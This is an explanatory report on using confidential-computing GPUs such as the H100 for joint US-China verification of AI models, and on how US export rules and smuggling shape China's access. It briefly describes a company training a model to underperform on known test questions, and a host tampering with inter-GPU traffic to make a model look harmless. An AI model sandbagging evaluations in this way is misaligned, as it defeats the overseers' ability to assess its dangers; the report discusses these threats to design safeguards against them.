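# US chip export controls and China's access to confidential-computing accelerators for joint AI verification

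## What a confidential-computing accelerator does and how two states could use one

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect code and data while a processor is working on them, so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter them. Nvidia, the US chip designer, brought it to AI with the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that serves as an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Some researchers have proposed that rival states use such chips for joint verification, in which they check each other's AI models or training runs under an agreement. The United States and China are the obvious pair, but US export controls restrict sales of the H100 and its successors to China, so China cannot freely buy the equipment.

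Suppose an agreement bars developers from releasing a powerful model until a test has shown how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector want to run that test on a model that a Chinese company keeps secret. The company's main asset is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the company needs confidentiality, meaning that the weights must not leak. The American inspector needs integrity, meaning that the score must come from the agreed test, run on the agreed model. If the company ran the test on its own machines and reported the score, it could use a less dangerous model or make the score up. The same problem arises with an American model and a Chinese inspector.

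Confidentiality also covers the test questions. A company that saw them in advance could train its model to do badly on exactly those tasks and look harmless. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem between AI companies and outside evaluators. An evaluator who sends questions through the company's ordinary online interface reveals them in plain text and has to trust any promise the company makes not to keep logs. The alternative is for the company to hand over its weights, which few will do. Commercial partners can rely on a contract and a court to enforce it, but two rival governments have neither.

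A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the isolated part of a processor where confidential computing takes place. Encryption has long protected stored files and network traffic, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and an administrator of the machine could then read it. A TEE prevents this. It also supports attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of its hardware, firmware and settings that an outsider can check. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, defines attestation as a way for users to verify that their workload is running unmodified in a genuine TEE.

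Two parties who distrust each other can share one. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short open program that takes in both balances, outputs the richer one's name, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts it in a TEE. Both then check a signed hash of the running software (a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program) before uploading their balances. The inspectors' problem is the same, with weights and test questions in place of the balances and a test score in place of the name.

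### How the H100 protects a computation

Nvidia documents its system only in outline. Nertney (2023) gives the company's account in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents.

The protection starts at manufacture, when Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and says it destroys all other copies of the private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip, and a certificate from Nvidia confirms that the chip is Nvidia's. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one small security processor inside the GPU can access the private key. The key and the circuitry around it are the chip's root of trust.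 If the key leaked, an impostor could forge the chip's signature on anything, and none of the later steps could be relied on.

When the operator switches the H100 to confidential mode, the chip resets, wipes its memory and registers, and turns on a hardware firewall before it opens its connection to the rest of the server. While starting up, it checks each piece of firmware and runs only what Nvidia has signed, a process called secure boot. It also records a hash, or measurement, of what it has loaded, which is called measured boot. A signature check alone would accept an old signed version with a known security flaw, but an outsider can use the measurement to identify which version is running. The operating mode also matters because, as Nvidia explains in a technical post on the H100, the chip can run with none of these protections, or in a developer mode that reopens some of the closed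 paths for debugging.

Once the chip is running, the firewall isolates a part of the GPU's memory called the compute protected region. The weights and the questions sit there unencrypted, because the arithmetic units can work only on plain data, so they stay confidential only if nobody can get into that memory. In confidential mode the H100 disables its debugging port and the performance counters, which an observer could use to guess what a program is doing. It also limits the data centre's remote-management link to basic readings of the card's health. Nertney considers the memory safe from common probing tools because it is in the same package as the processor, but says the design is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

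Data travels between the GPU and the server's central processor (CPU) over a connection that an operator could tap with equipment common in the industry. The driver software on the CPU and the GPU therefore begin with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both the same secret key without either sending it. The sender then encrypts each piece of data and places it in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that others on the machine can read. The receiver copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it there. The cipher also attaches a tag computed from the data and the key. If anyone changes the data on the way, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Both ends also count the messages and feed the count into the cipher, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if someone sends it again.

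Confidential computing mainly slows transfers between the CPU and GPU. Nertney puts their speed at about 4 gigabytes a second, so filling the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds. Computation on data already in the GPU runs at normal speed, so a test that loads a model once and then asks it thousands of questions should lose little time. Models too large for one chip are harder to run this way because the H100 has no directly encrypted link to neighbouring GPUs. Nvidia added one, for up to eight GPUs, in the later Blackwell generation.

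Before either side uploads a secret, it requests an attestation report from the GPU. The request contains a nonce, a single-use random number of at least 128 bits. The chip includes the nonce in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip signs the report with an attestation key that it derives at each full reset, and it certifies that key with the identity key stored in its fuses. This links the report to Nvidia's certificate authority through a chain of signatures.

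A valid signature shows that a real H100 wrote the report, but not that the chip is in a good state. To check the chip's state, the verifier first confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates involved, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each GPU model and driver version. Nvidia runs an online service that does the comparison and returns a signed verdict, and the user applies its own policy to decide whether to proceed. A site with no internet connection can run the comparison locally, but it may rely on an outdated revocation list. Either way, the certificates, revocation list and reference values all come from Nvidia, an American company, which may affect whether China would accept the result.

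### The CPU and the software

An H100 needs a CPU to load the program, hold the weights and questions before they go to the GPU, and run the driver that negotiates the keys. An operator who could read the CPU's memory could read the weights and questions there, even if the GPU were sealed. Nvidia's confidential mode therefore works only with a CPU that has its own TEE, in practice one with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Both run the user's software in a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the computer's software. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the operator's software cannot read.

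Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too, and they list flaws that researchers have found in both the Intel and AMD designs. A verification enclave (the confidential-computing machines that would run joint checks) therefore has at least two roots of trust, one in the GPU and one in the CPU. Inspectors have to check both, and a state building an enclave has to obtain both chips.

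Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software can be trusted. A program inside a perfectly sealed machine could still send the weights out over the network. Trask and colleagues address this with reproducible builds, which ensure that anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program, and so the same hash. Each inspector could compile the code at home, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the attestation report, without having to trust the other inspector or a central laboratory.

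Sometimes the code itself is secret, as the code that runs a company's model often is. Under the proposal, the owner can black out passages of such code if a tool inside the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. Only the CPU's maker can inspect the lowest layer, which consists of the CPU's microcode and security firmware. But this layer is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot tamper with it to target a particular victim.

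The design is not meant to guarantee that the test will run, and whoever hosts the machine can cut its power. This is less of a weakness for verification than for ordinary business use, because the other side would see a shutdown during an inspection and count it against the host.

Little of this is specific to Nvidia. A chip from any maker, American or Chinese, would need the features below to host such a test. Items 3, 4 and 7 mainly protect confidentiality, and the rest mainly protect integrity.

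1. A private key, unique to the chip, which the maker fixes in it at manufacture and which no software or operator can read, together with a public certificate.
2. A boot process that runs only firmware signed by an approved party and records a measurement of each layer it loads.
3. A region of memory that the host system, its administrators and its debugging tools cannot read or change while the chip is computing.
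4. An encrypted channel, with protection against alteration and replay, to a CPU that has a TEE of its own, and to other accelerators if the model needs more than one.
5. A signed attestation report that covers the chip's identity, firmware and operating mode and includes a fresh number chosen by the verifier.
6. Reference values and a revocation list that both states can obtain and check for themselves.
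7. Automatic erasure of memory and keys when the test ends or the chip resets.

### Who proposes this, and what pilots have tried

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (July 2025), contains the fullest proposal for using such chips between states. It calls the inspected state the Prover and the inspecting state the Verifier. Both would read a program's code, then encrypt their material so that only that program, running on specified hardware, could access it. The chip would run the program and sign the result.

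The Prover may worry that secret questions could be used to extract the model itself. Baker and colleagues answer that the program can limit its output to a word or two, such as "pass" or "fail", so very little information can get out. The program can also let the test question the model but not read individual weights.

An enclave can attest to a score for the weights loaded into it, but the company may later deploy different weights. The paper therefore proposes that the Prover's chips also sign certificates for their ordinary work. These could attest that a given model came from particular code and data, or that a given output came from a particular model. Whole data centres, not just one test machine, would then need trusted hardware. The certificates would still not cover models that a state never declares, which the paper leaves to other methods, including intelligence work and whistleblower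 programmes.

Baker and colleagues consider confidential computing helpful but not essential. Their on-chip scheme does require secure boot that nobody can disable unnoticed. On-chip features are only one of the six layers of verification they describe, and they expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to be inadequate against a determined state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different way to achieve the same use, with purpose-built secure devices running evaluations in which each party learns only the final result.

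Both papers refer to the same early trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. In 2024 staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a small evaluation across their organisations. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset as a stand-in for secret questions. The enclave was a container running OpenMined's PySyft software on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an H100.

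A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using dummy versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and could check the enclave through Nvidia's and Microsoft's attestation services. The enclave received the real model and data over an encrypted channel and ran the code. The researcher received the output, and the enclave shut down.

The trial tested the procedure rather than the model. With everyone on the same call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write the code together, run it and receive the result. Moving the files, running the test and returning the output took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were cooperative and had nothing at stake. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a real owner would want to hide. The trial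 showed that the parts worked together, but because the enclave held nothing secret, it could not show that anyone would trust an enclave with sensitive material.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model from the Gemini Flash Lite line without seeing its weights and without Google seeing their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a US non-profit that used prompts no model had ever processed. The tests ran on a single H100 with an Intel TDX processor in Google's cloud.

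Trask and colleagues report several compromises in this second pilot. Google's engineers could not remove all proprietary code from the software that runs the model, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system and get an identical hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google also owned the model and ran the data centre. AVERI accepted this arrangement, but a Chinese inspector checking an American model could not, because the party with the most to gain from a forged result would be vouching for the machine that produced it.

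### Where US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, no joint US-Chinese verification enclave exists, and neither government has announced a plan for one. Researchers have proposed the idea, but trials of it have involved only friendly organisations.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24 that the US and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both sides announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Official texts from both capitals, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not said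 publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

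It is also a poor fit for an enclave, which can test what a model does but cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. An agreement would need an enclave only if it set rules for the models themselves, such as the weapons test in the opening example, and the two governments have announced no such rule. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as their outstanding business.

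## What US export rules allow to be sent to China

US export rules restrict accelerators by how fast they calculate and move data. The limits don't depend on whether a chip can isolate its memory or sign an attestation report. The H100 and its successors need a license for export to China because of their speed, and the controls affect confidential computing only because Nvidia builds it into these chips.

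The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the controls, sorts products by code. Code 3A090 covers fast chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Encryption products fall mainly under 5A002 or, if they are mass-market goods, 5A992. An accelerator with confidential computing encrypts data, so it can fall under these codes too, and exporters can send many encryption products to China with little more than paperwork. In October 2023 BIS added entries 5A002.z and 5A992.z for encryption products that also reach the speed thresholds in 3A090 or 4A090, so exporters can no longer use the looser encryption rules to send fast chips to China.

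The z entries therefore also depend on speed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats them as related items under the same control as the main chip codes. They add no separate limit on speed or confidential computing, and a slow accelerator with the same encryption would fall outside them. An exporter may still have to satisfy the general encryption rules, but those are not specific to TEEs.

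### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers used

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The maker has to use the chip's theoretical maximum and may not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It can perform about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the product is almost the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore puts chips that work in different number formats on the same scale.

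The current rule also limits "total DRAM bandwidth", the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. A chip with modest processing speed but fast memory can therefore be a poor choice for training models and still run them well, which is all that a joint test of a finished model involves.

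The table compares five chips with the two limits BIS adopted in January 2026, a TPP of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Each chip's figures are approximate and apply to its fastest version.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
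| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its larger, faster memory. AMD's MI325X falls just under the TPP limit. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits by a wide margin.

### From the first controls to the H200 rule

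BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's 8-bit speed but had slower links, and legally sold it in China.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and adopted TPP. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, which ruled out the H800. BIS also added performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to stop companies from buying many small chips, each below the TPP limit, and combining them. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more could also need a license, depending on their density. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold, but gave it fast memory.

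In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license because of its memory and link speeds, and sales to China stopped. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume, and in August it began issuing licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

The United States next moved to allow sales of a much faster chip, Nvidia's H200. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces this step to Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025, where they discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler argued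 in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

### What an exporter has to show

Before the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send an H100 or H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a license unless the applicant overcame that presumption. Under the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the chip is below both limits and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS can still refuse, and it presumes denial if an application lacks the required certifications.

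The first group of conditions protects American buyers. The exporter has to certify that there is enough of the product in the United States and that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for US customers. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, separately for each product, from the date the product first went on sale to the date of the application.

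Every shipment must also pass through an independent laboratory that is located and headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. The laboratory can test a sample it picks from each batch. The specifications the rule names are TPP, memory bandwidth, the speed of links to other chips and the amount of memory in the chip's package. BIS's press release describes the testing as a check of "performance and security", but the rule requires no test of the features a verification enclave would rely on, such as secure boot or attestation.

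The laboratory testing requirement also helps the government collect tariff revenue. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the testing requirement may get around this, because chips made abroad have to enter the United States before they go to China, which makes them subject to the import tariff.

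The remaining conditions concern who uses the chips and for what. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No military or military-intelligence user may have access to them, even remotely. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it secures the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other countries. The buyer may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees.

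A Chinese company that wanted H200s for an enclave could in principle meet these conditions, but not if the enclave gave access to Chinese military-intelligence staff. A government might well want such people among its inspectors.

CNAS doubts that BIS can enforce much of this, because companies in China can pass chips to one another and Chinese law requires them to assist the military and security services. CNAS also thinks a certificate about supply is unlikely to be honest, because the H200 shares production and packaging lines with Blackwell chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, whose chief executive had said its advanced capacity was about a third of demand.

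### How many chips the cap allows

CNAS estimates that the 50 percent cap would let China buy computing power equal to roughly 890,000 H200s. It starts from an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. CNAS attributes about 2 million of those sales to the H200, because that chip reached the market only in the second quarter of 2024. AMD's sales of the MI325X add the equivalent of 97,000 H200s. CNAS assumes that 85 percent of the total went to users in the United States, which gives about 1.8 million, and the cap allows half of that.

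The 85 percent figure is the least certain part of the estimate because CNAS derives it from the American share of the computing power in AI supercomputers outside China in early 2025, not from sales records. The cap should change little over time, however, because it grows only when American buyers purchase more H200s, and they have mostly moved on to newer chips.

The estimate covers only the H200 and MI325X, which CNAS expects the administration to favour because they are the only chips that both qualify under the rule and fall under the tariff. If BIS licensed every eligible chip, including the H100, the figure would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. For comparison, CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. The export figures describe what the rule permits, and actual sales have been far smaller.

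### What BIS still presumes it will refuse

Blackwell is the most important exclusion. In July 2026 Forkast reported that the B100, B200 and GB200 remained fully restricted and that the government was still reviewing the B30A, a slower Blackwell chip. The exclusion affects verification beyond the difference in speed, because the H100 lacks Blackwell's direct encrypted links between GPUs. The January rule therefore opens a way to buy the first generation of confidential-computing accelerators but not the one better suited to large models.

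The cap would also obstruct any chip Nvidia designed specially for China or for verification. BIS sets the limit at half of American sales of the same product, so a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero. A newly designed chip would also fail the requirement to have been on sale by January 2026. BIS could license it only by overcoming the presumption of denial or by writing a new rule.

Even for the H200, the easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial in these cases:

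- shipments to China from a third country, even if the chip is an H200;
- exports to a company outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China;
- exports to the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries to which China belongs;
- transfers of a chip within China.

US rules treat a change of user inside a country as a transfer that may need its own license, which could directly affect an enclave. If a Chinese cloud company bought H200s under a license and later wanted to give some to a joint inspection body, it would probably need BIS's permission again, and BIS would review the request with a presumption of denial. The two governments therefore could not assume that chips licensed for business would be available for verification.

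The November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres appears to leave the January policy in place. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes includes none to that policy. On December 4, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the H200 was still open to case-by-case approval, though Nvidia had stopped selling the chips under its licenses.

### Congress and the defence bill

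BIS can change all of these policies without Congress. It could allow Blackwell exports or ban H200 exports again at any time. Congress is now close to limiting that power by attaching three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for direct sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one version in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that it would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years and give Congress the kind of oversight it has over arms sales. Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in April, and in July he announced that it was in the Senate's defence bill. His summary, reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes an 18-month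 ban on the most advanced chips. For slower chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to agree, and leaders expected to release the combined text within days. Congress had not passed it as of early December. The second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

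Shortly after Scott gave that approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Lutnick's department would have to approve any license for verification hardware, and senators from both parties are already questioning how the department and Nvidia have handled China.

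The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, was stricter than the July summary suggests. It would have cancelled every existing license to export covered chips to China and required BIS to refuse all new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The summary of the defence-bill version mentions the strategy but not the cancellations or refusals, so the negotiators may have dropped them.

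Two other parts of the April text would make an enclave in China harder to equip if they stay in the bill. The first is a lower threshold for new products. The bill's most restricted class generally starts at a TPP of 21,000, the same threshold that BIS uses. But for data-centre chips first sold after January 1, 2026, it starts at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score, and lower still for dense chips. A new accelerator built for verification could therefore fall into the same class as Blackwell even if it were much slower than chips that BIS may already license. Ordinary CPUs, the other half of an enclave, are exempt.

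The second concerns the user. Before approving a license for a slower chip, BIS would have to certify that it had enforceable ways to ensure that the recipient never supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly. It would also have to send Congress the application and its reasoning at least 30 days before approval. BIS could hardly certify this for a Chinese state body, and a private Chinese host would face the objection that Chinese law can compel it to help the state.

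## Which confidential-computing chips China already has

China already has several kinds of confidential-computing accelerators despite the US export rules. Nvidia supports confidential mode on two chips it designed for the Chinese market, the H20 and the H800, and China's Alibaba Cloud rents out machines in Beijing that use this mode. But China lacks a reliable supply of newer chips and a fully encrypted way to run one model across several of them.

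### The H20 and H800

Nvidia's August release notes for the software behind confidential mode list the oldest firmware version that works on each Hopper chip (Nvidia, 2025). The H100 and H200 share one entry, and the H20 and H800 each have their own, so Nvidia kept the feature when it slowed the H20 and H800 down to comply with US rules.

The H20 combines slow arithmetic with fast memory, but it can still run large models. In *Together with SGLang* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe adapting their software to this imbalance to run DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, on H20s. An enclave that tests finished models could also use H20s, although they would process long questions more slowly than H100s.

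### Alibaba's confidential GPU service

Alibaba Cloud's guide *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, last updated in March 2026, is better evidence that confidential mode is used in China than firmware support, which doesn't prove that anyone uses it. The guide explains how to rent gn8v-tee machines in Zone L of the company's Beijing region. Each machine combines an Intel CPU running TDX with one or eight Nvidia GPUs, so China also has the CPU half of an enclave.

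Alibaba doesn't name the GPU, but the specifications strongly suggest it is the H20. The eight-GPU machines use a mode that Nvidia offers only on Hopper chips. Alibaba Cloud lists 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 39.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second for each GPU. These figures match the 96-gigabyte H20 that Zhang and colleagues used. The standard server versions of the H100 and H800 have 80 gigabytes, and the H200 has 141. Nvidia's GH200 also comes with 96 gigabytes, but it pairs the GPU with Nvidia's own CPU, whereas Alibaba uses Intel Xeons. If the chips are H20s, Alibaba could have bought them legally.

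The ordinary version of the service offers one, two, four or eight GPUs, but the confidential version offers only one or eight, because Nvidia's software supports confidential computing only on a single Hopper GPU or a full server of eight.

One of Alibaba's examples comes close to the procedure an enclave would follow. In Alibaba Cloud's *Build an OpenClaw confidential AI agent on heterogeneous confidential computing instances*, updated in May 2026, the customer audits the source code, builds a disk image from it and publishes the expected measurements in a public log. The customer checks the machine's attestation before sending it the disk-encryption keys, which Alibaba never receives. But by default the deployment tool installs a debugging image that allows remote login. Inspectors would have to insist on the production image, which removes that access.

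### Licensed and smuggled chips

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That total may include H20s and complete servers as well as H200s, so the number of chips is unclear. If the sales were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, they would amount to 80,000 chips, about 9 percent of the 890,000 that CNAS estimated the January rule would allow.

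On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, gave the only hint of a motive when he said the board recognised that national security was changing the company's market (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Chinese buyers keep the chips they already have, but anyone planning an enclave can't count on more licensed shipments.

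Smuggling has probably brought in many more chips. The best-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks where AI chips go after manufacture. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 12, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to fit under US limits. The firm repeated the figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026).

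Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which implies one kilowatt per chip. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the same total would supply 1 million GPUs. Both numbers are rough, and SemiAnalysis's estimate depends on its own model of production and shipments.

Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That figure is less useful here because it includes rented chips that never enter China.

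Not every smuggled chip could run an enclave. US controls also cover the A100, the H100's predecessor, which has no confidential mode, and SemiAnalysis's headline figure doesn't separate the chips by generation. But even if only 1 percent of a million chips could run an enclave, that would be 10,000 chips, and each of the two pilots described earlier used a single H100.

Banned Nvidia Blackwell racks have also reached a Chinese data centre, Haslam (2026) reported on November 28 in *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*. Whether they could host an enclave depends on the model. Nvidia's August 2025 notes list confidential mode for B200 servers with Intel or AMD CPUs, but not for GB200 racks, which use Nvidia's own CPU.

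### Running a model across several chips

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, too much for one H20. Alibaba Cloud's *Build measured LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance* compresses a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4 bits per parameter, or about 43 gigabytes, so that it fits on one GPU. Compression can change a model's answers, though, so inspectors would want to test the version the company deploys.

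The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would almost fill seven H20s, so in practice the model needs eight, which have 768 gigabytes of memory in total. Engineers usually split each layer of such a model across all the GPUs in a server. The GPUs combine their partial results before starting the next layer, and they repeat this for every word or word fragment the model reads or writes.

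Hopper's full confidential mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine. To use eight, an operator has to choose a different setting, which Nvidia calls Protected PCIe. It encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPUs, but not data travelling directly between GPUs. In this setting, Nvidia's status tool shows the single-GPU confidential mode as off, and Alibaba tells customers to expect this.

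The weights can reach each GPU over the encrypted connection from the CPU, so they don't have to cross the exposed links. The intermediate results do have to cross them, and those results depend on both the weights and the test questions. If a Chinese company hosted a test of its own model using secret American questions and could tap the links, it could run guessed questions through its own copy of the weights and compare the results with the traffic. If an American model ran on the same machine, the traffic could reveal something about its weights. A host that could change the data in transit could also alter the model's answers to make it look harmless.

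Tapping the links would require physical access to the inside of the server, and probably specialised equipment. A business renting a machine from a reputable cloud company might accept that risk, but rival states might not, because the host controls the building and has a strong reason to tap the links. As Nertney noted, the H100 is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks anyway, but the exposed links add another point of attack.

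The eight-GPU mode has a further limit in long tests because Nvidia's software can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. Each key has a finite supply of counter values. When these run out, data transfers fail, and users have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Confidential mode also rules out the fast direct connection between GPUs and network cards, so spreading a model over several servers would be slow with the usual software.

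Engineers might avoid the exposed links by giving each GPU its own virtual machine and a consecutive group of the model's layers. Nvidia's August 2025 release allows several such virtual machines on one server. Each would run its layers, encrypt the result on the CPU and pass it to the next. For DeepSeek-R1, the result for each word fragment would be 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. At the 4 gigabytes a second that Nertney reports for encrypted transfers, sending this would take about 4 millionths of a second. Delays from starting each transfer and coordinating the machines would probably matter more than bandwidth. Inspectors would also have to attest all eight virtual machines. The published pilots used one GPU each, so they did not test this arrangement.

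Blackwell offers a simpler solution because its hardware can encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs. But in August 2025 Nvidia's software still limited the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine and couldn't replace keys during operation on Blackwell. Nvidia called the one-GPU limit temporary and expected a later release to remove it. An inspector who is offered B200s would therefore need to check the driver version as well as the chip.

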